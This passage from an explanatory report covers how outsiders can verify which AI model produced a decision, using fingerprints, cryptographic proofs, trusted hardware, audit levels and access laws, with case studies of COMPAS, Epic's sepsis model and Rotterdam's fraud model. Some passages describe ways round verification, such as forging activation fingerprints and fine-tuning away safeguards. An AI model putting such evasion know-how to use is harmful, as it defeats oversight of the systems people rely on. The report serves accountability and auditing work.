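These results help a regulator who wants to know whether an office generally runs the model it claims to. They are less useful to a claimant who worries that someone changed a single word, from "approve" to "refuse", and let the model write the rest. A score of 3.2 on one token in a 600-token recommendation raises the average by only about 0.005, while 4-bit compression raised the average to around 0.05. The checker should therefore look at the largest scores as well. A high score still doesn't prove tampering, because honest runs occasionally produced scores above 4.

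The researchers also tried the method on five public services that offered the same Llama model, using greedy decoding so they did not need a seed. Two services matched what they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two used an older conversation template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Activation-DiFR, from the same researchers, requires more help from the provider but far less text. While the model runs, the provider records a short fingerprint of its activations at some or all tokens. These are lists of at least 4,096 numbers in modern language models, and a random projection reduces each list to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between lists. The checker runs the same text through a trusted copy, applies the same projection and measures the distance between the two fingerprints:

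distance = ‖P·a − P·a′‖

Here a and a′ are the provider's and the checker's activations, and P is the projection. With only two tokens, the check detected 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 under the stricter limit on false alarms.

The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, which it can do without having written it. Officials could write a refusal themselves, run the right model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where the stakes are high. Fingerprints remove the main financial reason to cheat, because a provider that answers with a cheaper model still has to run the expensive one to produce the fingerprints.

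Both methods require the checker to hold the weights. For an open-weight model, anyone could be the checker. For a closed model, it has to be the provider or a body the provider trusts with the weights, such as a regulator or a court-appointed expert. That body could hash the weights it receives and compare the result with the office's commitment. The claimant would then have to trust that body, but would no longer depend on the provider's word.

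### Proofs that need no copy of the model

A cryptographic proof lets people check a run without the weights. This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a company states that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), X and W, gives Y. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

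X(Wr) = Yr

This test takes about three million multiplications. If Y is wrong anywhere and the checker picks each number in r from two billion possible values, the chance of missing the error is at most one in two billion. Proof systems for language models apply related tests to every step of the computation, and use commitments so the checker does not need to see W.

Until recently, proving a model's output took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cited a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At one proof per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Newer systems prove many tokens together. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. *Anthropic open-sources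 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its speed and cost. Solberg (2026) presented a rival system the same month in *Sable*. The table compares the two systems with a newer measurement of zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
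|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, when proving many requests together | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A proof for 16,384 tokens, which might cover the transcript of an hour's hearing, took 398 seconds. At the same rate, that is about 28 cents, far less than the cost of an appeal. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary serving, which is far too much for every chatbot reply but may be acceptable for a decision about someone's income.

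FlashProve's speed is less impressive given how little each proof covers. According to Solberg, a proof under the default policy checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the preceding text. Fully checking a 600-token refusal that way could take 600 proofs. An optional policy covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. This description comes from a competitor, but anyone can check these design choices in the published code.

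Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model used the seed. Its weakness is that each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, a number that an office deciding 400 claims a week would reach in less than a year. Such leaks do not matter for open-weight models.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary model on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so quality need not suffer much. But an office that may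 need to prove an answer later has to use the whole-number version from the start, because it cannot prove an answer that the ordinary model produced.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove that restriction by proving replies from ordinary serving software, with random sampling and a hidden system prompt. This is much closer to what a benefits office would need. So far the system has taken 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that its proofs reveal nothing is still incomplete.

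A less computationally demanding option is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. However, the provider also has to reveal some of the weights, so repeated checks would gradually expose a closed model.

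The proof software could also contain errors. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol sound in Lean, a computer proof checker. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast verifier on every test proof. Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

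Trusted execution environments avoid most of the computation that cryptographic proofs require by relying on the maker of the chip. The hardware runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, called a "measurement", with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

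Attestation can show that a genuine chip loaded particular software. If that software also hashes the weights, attestation can show that the chip loaded a particular model. Cai and colleagues consider it promising because it slows a model down much less than zero-knowledge proofs do, but the provider has to install the hardware and agree to use it. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer's chip design and key handling. Even after the chip has measured the software, attackers may be able to exploit a bug in it.

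Physical access is a further problem, since the company under suspicion often owns the machine or rents it from a business partner. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that NVIDIA's own paper on its H100 GPU excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the protection covers. A government that wants to conceal a treaty breach might attempt such an attack, though an office that only wants to save money is unlikely to.

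The same hardware can support an attested audit, in which the chip runs a test instead of a decision. The provider loads encrypted weights, the auditor loads encrypted test cases, and neither sees what the other loaded. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hash of the weights, the hash of the test program and the score. If the benefits office later attests to the same hash of the weights, claimants know that the office is using the model the auditor tested.

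Without such a check, the system in use can easily differ from the one that was tested. Kroll and colleagues note that many US jurisdictions require voting software to be certified, yet officials have often installed uncertified updates to get new features or bug fixes. Attestation would reveal the mismatch, but not whether the update did any harm.

### Rebuilding software from its source

A measurement is only a string of characters. To learn what it stands for, an outsider needs to connect it to source code that people can read. A compiler translates source code into the binary file that the computer runs. Someone who tampers with the compiling computer can insert malicious code into the binary without changing the source.

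A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets an identical binary. Outsiders can then compile the program and compare its hash with that of the official version. Debian, Tails and NixOS, three free operating systems, have worked on this for years. On trusted hardware, if the serving program's build is reproducible, experts can read its source, compile it, and confirm that its hash matches the one the chip reported. The provider doesn't have to reveal the weights.

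In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) proposes extending the practice to models and defines seven requirements for doing so. Training corresponds to compiling, and the weights to the binary. Repeating the training exactly requires the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers, the software versions and the hardware. Publishing the weights alone does not let anyone check how the developer made them. Even full disclosure may not be enough, because details such as how work is scheduled across many computers can change the result.

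Researchers have exactly repeated the training of smaller models. Hatta describes a method that records the random choices and removes variation from the hardware, which its developers used to reproduce six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. For large language models, the cost of retraining is a much greater obstacle. Much training data also contains personal or copyrighted material that developers may not be free to share. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Building one could show that the training process works, but not that it produced a particular set of weights.

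A claimant rarely needs anyone to rebuild the model. If the office committed to its weights before the decision, a tribunal can verify that those weights produced the refusal without knowing how the developer produced them. Rebuilding would be more useful to an authority that suspects someone secretly altered the training data to make the model misbehave in rare cases. A rebuild could confirm that the declared data produced the weights, but if that data contained the harmful examples, someone would still have to find them.

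### When the office applies the wrong rule correctly

Suppose the system prompt tells the model that anyone who leaves a job voluntarily is ineligible for benefits, but the law makes an exception for people with good cause. The office commits to the prompt, uses it for everyone and proves every run. All the proofs are valid, yet the office wrongly refuses every claimant who had good cause. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that software can be mathematically proven to match a specification that is incorrect or unlawful.

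Proofs can cover some aspects of fairness if those aspects are defined precisely. An office could run each file again with the claimant's gender reversed and prove that the recommendation stayed the same, without revealing the file or the model. That would be stronger evidence than a promise not to discriminate. But the proof would cover only the change the office chose to make, and the rest of the file might still indicate the claimant's gender, for instance through a career history or a period of maternity leave.

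Accuracy is harder to prove, because the proof system has no access to the right answers. An office could prove that its model scored 90% on a set of old appeals, but not that the rulings used to score it were right. To judge whether the prompt misstates the law, a tribunal has to read the prompt. It can use the commitment to check that this is the prompt the office used.

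## Proposals for giving outsiders access

A tribunal can order an office to show it a prompt. Researchers, auditors and claimants' advisers usually have no such power, so they can check only what companies and offices let them use. Proposals to give them more access range from a better interface for researchers to compulsory audits. Most deal more with the companies that develop models than with the offices that use them.

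### Use of a model without a copy of it

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it private. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model through an interface or in a secure setting, with limits on what they can do.

A model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file can retrain the model to remove its safeguards or pass it on, and the developer can never take it back. Withholding part of the file doesn't solve this. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found replacement code online had the full model, and the others couldn't generate any text.

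An interface lets the developer set rules, monitor use and withdraw abilities that turn out to be dangerous. These controls can also hinder reproduction. The developer could, for example, withdraw the model behind a disputed decision. Shevlane also suggests limiting the number of queries to stop people from training a copy on the model's answers, but an adviser who needs 385 runs of one file could easily hit such a limit.

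In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Shevlane suggested that researchers could have special logins with deeper access than customers get, and that governments could require developers to let outsiders study any model in use at scale. Without such a rule, critics need permission from the company they might criticise. Shevlane accepted that critics would object to developers deciding who may examine their models, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

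### What a research interface would offer

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what outside researchers would need from an interface to AI models, drawing on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 14 used models from the researchers' own organisations and nine used open models. None of the 25 relied only on a commercial interface, but five of the 15 papers on testing models did.

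Researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions because they lacked information. One attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the developer had not trained it that way.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that a research interface provide:

- fixed versions of models that stay available after newer ones come out;
- logits, and a choice of sampling methods;
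- fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning;
- information about which model is answering and how the developer trained it.

Access to logits could save an adviser a lot of work. Suppose the office's prompt makes the model begin its recommendation with either "approve" or "refuse". With logits, the adviser could learn from a single request that "approve" has a probability of 70%. Without logits, estimating that figure to within 5 percentage points takes about 323 runs. The single-request method doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the recommendation then depends on reasoning that varies between runs.

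Comparing models in the same family could help outsiders locate the cause of a fault. If a model treats foreign surnames differently only after fine-tuning, for example, the fine-tuning is probably responsible.

The recommended interface does not let researchers read or change activations. Bucknall and Trager left this out because the information is sensitive and the methods that use it were immature. They noted that someone with extensive access to activations can approximate the weights. They expected that outsiders might need such access later, if interpretability became a reliable way to assess models.

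Outsiders using the interface would also need the seed and server records from the provider to repeat a run exactly. Even then, the interface gives them access to the developer's model, not the office's system.

Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive details only to trusted researchers who agree not to share them. They acknowledge that this could keep those researchers from publishing results that depend on the details.

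### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs permission to test it. Anyone who has the office's records can attempt an exact re-run, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The drawback is the loss of control that worried Shevlane. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety measures.

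Open models also used to be much weaker. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described the best downloadable models as "maybe borderline viable" for studying some kinds of behaviour. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The gap still matters to researchers who study the newest abilities, but a benefits office rarely needs those. If last spring's closed models could summarise a claim file well enough, an open model can probably do it now.

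Publication does not give outsiders access to models that a company uses only internally. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, raises the possibility of a growing gap between the access that a leading company's employees have and what outside researchers and auditors can get.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than Bucknall and Trager's interface would provide. They list the tests that each kind of access makes possible:

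- Queries allow auditors to run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, and search for failures by trial and error.
- Output probabilities show whether a change to the input is pushing the model towards a failure, even if the answer stays the same.
- Gradients make the search for failures faster and turn up inputs that people would be unlikely to try, such as strings of apparent nonsense.
- Access to activations lets auditors alter them directly, which can expose faults that ordinary text rarely triggers. It also lets them study the model's mechanisms.
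- Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove.
- Documents, code and training data help auditors trace a fault to its source and concentrate on what the company's own tests missed.

Outsiders can sometimes get around these limits. Researchers used an open model's gradients to develop several attacks that turned out to be among the most effective on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2.

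Casper and colleagues also argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may give people false confidence. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers also fear that early auditing practices will become the legal standard. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs.

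The argument is convincing for rare failures and deliberate attacks, where one bad input can cause harm. It is weaker for a claimant who wants to know how often the system refuses a particular file, since gradients would not improve that estimate. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees similarly thought queries were enough for many tests in 2023, though some expected that to change as models improved.

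Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical safeguards let auditors run their tools on the weights remotely without being able to copy them. Auditors could first develop a test on a mock model, then send it to the developer to run on the real one.
- Physical safeguards bring auditors to a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, already works on site at nuclear facilities.
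- Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements, penalties and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

They concede that remote access needs more research, because some results that look harmless could help someone reconstruct the weights. They also point out that the developer's own staff already know many of the secrets auditors would learn, and that competitors regularly try to hire those staff. This weakens the case for refusing all deeper access, although every additional person with access adds some risk.

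### Four levels of assurance

A team that spent three weeks sending queries and a team that spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

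| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as of January 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months of queries to versions of one system, with some internal information | Most of what the company states | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to models' internals, with company records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
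| AAL-3 | Several years of full access to models, staff and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

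Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models, which they define as those no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, reproduction becomes part of the audit. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, and they check statistically that the model they examined is the one customers use.

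Under these proposals, auditors would also document their methods well enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. An oversight body could then detect a careless audit by having someone else redo it. This would not catch a mistake that both auditors make, such as relying on the same unsuitable test.

The top two levels are not yet feasible for three reasons. First, auditors would need confidence that the company has shown them everything that matters, which is hard when an employee can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry the weights out on a memory stick. Second, the information that would reassure them is often what the company most needs to protect. Third, they would have to monitor the company continuously, because a finding can become outdated almost immediately. The suggested remedies include rewards for whistleblowers, records of how the company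 uses its computing power, cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware, and auditors who work inside the company.

Under the proposal, a finding is valid only while its stated conditions hold. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

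There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. The monitoring of 189 model endpoints described earlier found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate held steady, about 58% of endpoints would change at least once between annual audits. If every change counted, most certificates would lapse early, but letting companies decide which changes count would give them an incentive to call changes minor.

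The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the company could publish a summary for the public that the auditor confirms is fair. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may be lenient with companies that choose and pay them, and call for other payment models. Their proposal covers developers' safety and security practices and does not directly address organisations that build on the models. A claimant might therefore learn nothing about the benefits office's prompt from even an excellent AAL-2 report.

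### Different information for different people

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that an organisation making decisions on the public's behalf also has interests of its own, so courts and regulators should not simply accept its reasons for secrecy. For example, an office might say that claimants would exploit a published rule when it really wants to hide that the rule is badly designed.

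Cofone and Strandburg would first require the office to publish its outcomes for different groups and its error profile, meaning how often it makes each type of error, overall and by group. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 eligible claimants but wrongly pays only 10 of every 1,000 ineligible ones. The office may have designed it to save money at the expense of people entitled to benefits. It would then have to justify the imbalance or disclose more about the system.

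The error profile also helps to test the claim that disclosure would let people cheat. Disclosure carries little risk if a system is very accurate, because the way to get a favourable decision is usually to qualify for one, or if it is very inaccurate, because there is little accuracy to lose. The worry is most plausible for systems between these extremes. Even then, the office can publish facts that claimants cannot exploit, such as the sources of the training data, and show the rest to an independent auditor or an expert agency.

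Some offices may not know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this is a warning sign, and that a legal duty to publish the rates would make offices collect the evidence. Their reply is good where the law provides a clear right answer, but weaker for decisions such as housing priority, where the official scores and the caseworkers disagree. An office could also make its error profile look better by choosing easy cases, so outsiders would need to repeat the measurement on cases they choose. Cofone and Strandburg accept that auditors need code, data and implementation details to check reproducibility.

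### Protection for people who test

Permission to use a model does not always include permission to test it. Companies write terms of service to prevent misuse, but an honest tester may have to do things that look like misuse, such as trying to provoke harmful answers. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers may hold back because they fear legal action or the loss of their accounts. Auditors also risk being sued by a company that disputes their findings. Because they usually have much less money than the developers, they may decline to audit the riskiest systems.

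A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow stated rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend one that protects testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers would have to act in good faith, report what they find responsibly, and not steal or misuse sensitive information. They would not get blanket immunity, and the rules should ensure that at least one of the developer and the auditor is liable for harm.

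Companies could promise much of this without a new law, as many already do for researchers who report security flaws. For statistical reproduction, the promise should probably cover large numbers of nearly identical queries, because automated systems could easily flag them as abuse. A company's promise cannot protect testers from legal action by others, so an adviser who uploads a claimant's medical records still has to comply with privacy law.

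### Laws that require access

Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028 under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Developers will also have new duties to report risks, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes the audits as independent reviews of companies' safety practices. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. That seems too strong a description of the audits, because a company can follow its procedures and still release a model with a serious fault.

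Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers studying risks to society request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act does not apply to a benefits office's decision system. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request, and the platform can ask for changes if releasing the data would cause significant security problems or expose trade secrets. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and commit to making their results available free of charge. They receive data rather than a copy of the ranking system, so they can look for patterns in what it did but usually cannot run it again.

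Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials if necessary. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. But they want several governments to endorse the new body's standards, and suggest that those governments could appoint and remove its board members. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI for high-stakes uses. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that policymakers could ban the continued use of a system if nobody can provide its error profile.

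### What each arrangement would let outsiders repeat

Most of these proposals do not cover re-running a single decision, so the table shows what the access would allow in principle. Outsiders would also need an office's prompt and document search to test its complete system.

| Arrangement | Exact re-run | Statistical reproduction | External validation | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial interface | Rarely, because the provider holds the records | Yes, within query limits | Yes, within query limits | The tester, subject to the terms of service |
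| Bucknall and Trager's research interface | Only if the provider adds the seed and server records | Yes, on a fixed version | Yes | The researcher, without confidential details |
| Published weights | Yes, with the office's records | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Secure access as Casper and colleagues propose | Yes, if the records exist | Yes | Yes | The auditor, as far as the contract allows |
| AAL-1 audit | Not normally | Yes | Yes | The company, in a summary the auditor confirms |
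| AAL-2 audit | Possibly, for sampled runs with full records | Yes | Yes | The company, in a summary the auditor confirms |
| Published error profile | No | No | No, only the office's own figures | Anyone |
| Digital Services Act data | No | No, only analysis of past outputs | Partly, if past cases have known answers | The researchers, who must publish free of charge |

Published weights give outsiders the most freedom, but an office can use an open model and still keep its prompt secret. A government can deal with this in the purchase contract, which could require the supplier to keep full records until the last appeal deadline, provide a test account that runs the complete system, and let outside testers publish their results. The office would have to agree to these terms before anyone knew what the tests would find.

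## What outsiders found when they re-ran or re-tested decision systems

Outsiders who test real decision systems rarely have the test account and full records that such a contract could provide. Some have used only public records, others have persuaded a city to release its model, and one team got its most useful data by accident. They found serious faults at every level of access, but almost never by repeating a single decision exactly.

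### COMPAS risk scores in Florida

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now part of equivant), keeps the calculation secret. When the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, it could neither inspect the software nor send it test cases. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters instead used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to about 80,000 criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

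The table gives the results for the defendants whom ProPublica could follow for two years. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

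ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this conclusion, using a different definition of fairness. It gave the most weight to the last row, which showed that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had the arithmetic right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) examines why the two measures conflict, and the reason lies in an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

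false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who are arrested again, PPV is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and FNR is the share of people arrested again whom the score rated low. If a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, then with the re-arrest rates in the table it would still wrongly rate as higher risk 46% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again and 28% of the white ones. As long as the re-arrest rates differ and the score makes mistakes, the groups must differ in PPV, FNR or the share wrongly rated higher risk. Outsiders could not determine which of these measures matters most by running COMPAS again.

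ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the two-year datasets included too many people who had reoffended. This inflates the re-arrest rates and the positive predictive value (PPV) but leaves the gap in false positives largely intact.

### An attempt to rebuild the formula

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested that description without the software. They added county probation records to ProPublica's data and looked at the lowest scores at each age. Many of the people with those scores had no earlier record, so age should account for nearly all of their score. If the guide were accurate, the lowest scores would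 lie along a straight line, but they lay along a curve. In the general score, each extra year lowered the unrounded result by about 0.056 points up to age 33, but by only 0.021 points after 50.

The curve undermined another of ProPublica's claims. The reporters had calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later offending. But they had sorted people into only three age groups. Race and age are correlated in the data, so grouping ages so broadly can make some of the effect of age look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's result, then found that adding race to their own models barely improved their predictions of people's scores. They concluded that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. The error rates in the table remain unequal,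 and Rudin and colleagues noted that a model using only age would look just as unfair on ProPublica's measure.

Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction of COMPAS because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. Northpointe replied that its guide was an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age before using it. They also learned from the reply that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges.

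The most troubling cases remained unexplained. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk might have mistyped the record, the program might have miscalculated, or the formula might really produce that score. An exact re-run with the recorded inputs, and then a run with the correct ones, would probably have shown which explanation was right. Neither outsiders nor the defendants could do this, which left the defendants in much the same position as the Houston teachers. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS but required a written warning that the company does not reveal how it weighs the factors.

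### Whether COMPAS beats untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS's secret formula predicted reoffending better than ordinary people or a simpler formula could. Each of 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula with only two inputs also came close to COMPAS's accuracy.

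equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the researchers had probably built and tested their formula on the same data, which tends to exaggerate accuracy. It also denied that the risk score used 137 inputs, as the study stated, and gave the number as six. Rudin and colleagues put the number behind the violence score at up to 26. Two years after the study, outsiders still could not agree with the company on how many facts about a person went into the calculation.

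Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. The original finding was reproducible, yet it did not support a general conclusion that such tools add nothing to human judgement.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Hospitals can test a secret model on their own patients, because they see both its scores and what happens to the patients. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the large US medical records software supplier Epic Systems, to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the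 model scored each patient every 15 minutes.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

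Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and it disputed the study. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and ignored scores from after treatment began. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. That seems right, since a warning has little value once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

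The Michigan team measured the failure without knowing how the model computed its scores. Finding the cause took some knowledge of its design, but a list of inputs was enough to identify a possible cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotics as an input contributed to the poor results, because a high score could then partly reflect a suspicion the doctor already had.

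*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, close to the Michigan figure. But it estimated that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. AUCs in individual validations have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

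Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. Across 227,091 visits at four health systems, the 2026 study found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the alerted patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's settings could easily miss patients or give its staff too many alerts. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original.

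### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists in the Netherlands got much more direct access to a decision system. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Investigators made some show bank statements and searched the homes of others. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model for a project with WIRED.

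The reporters had sent information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first gave them source code, a list of inputs and internal evaluations, and after a year of negotiation it released the trained model. For privacy reasons, it withheld the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The web file containing the charts turned out to hold the real records, without names or postcodes. As The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out, no other city had handed over its model, and the public got a full picture only six years after Rotterdam began using its model.

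The model combined 315 inputs through 500 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The reporters tested the effect of a characteristic by changing it and running the model again. For gender, they made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared each person's two scores. They repeated the tests on artificial records in case the results depended on the original training data. The model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch, among others.

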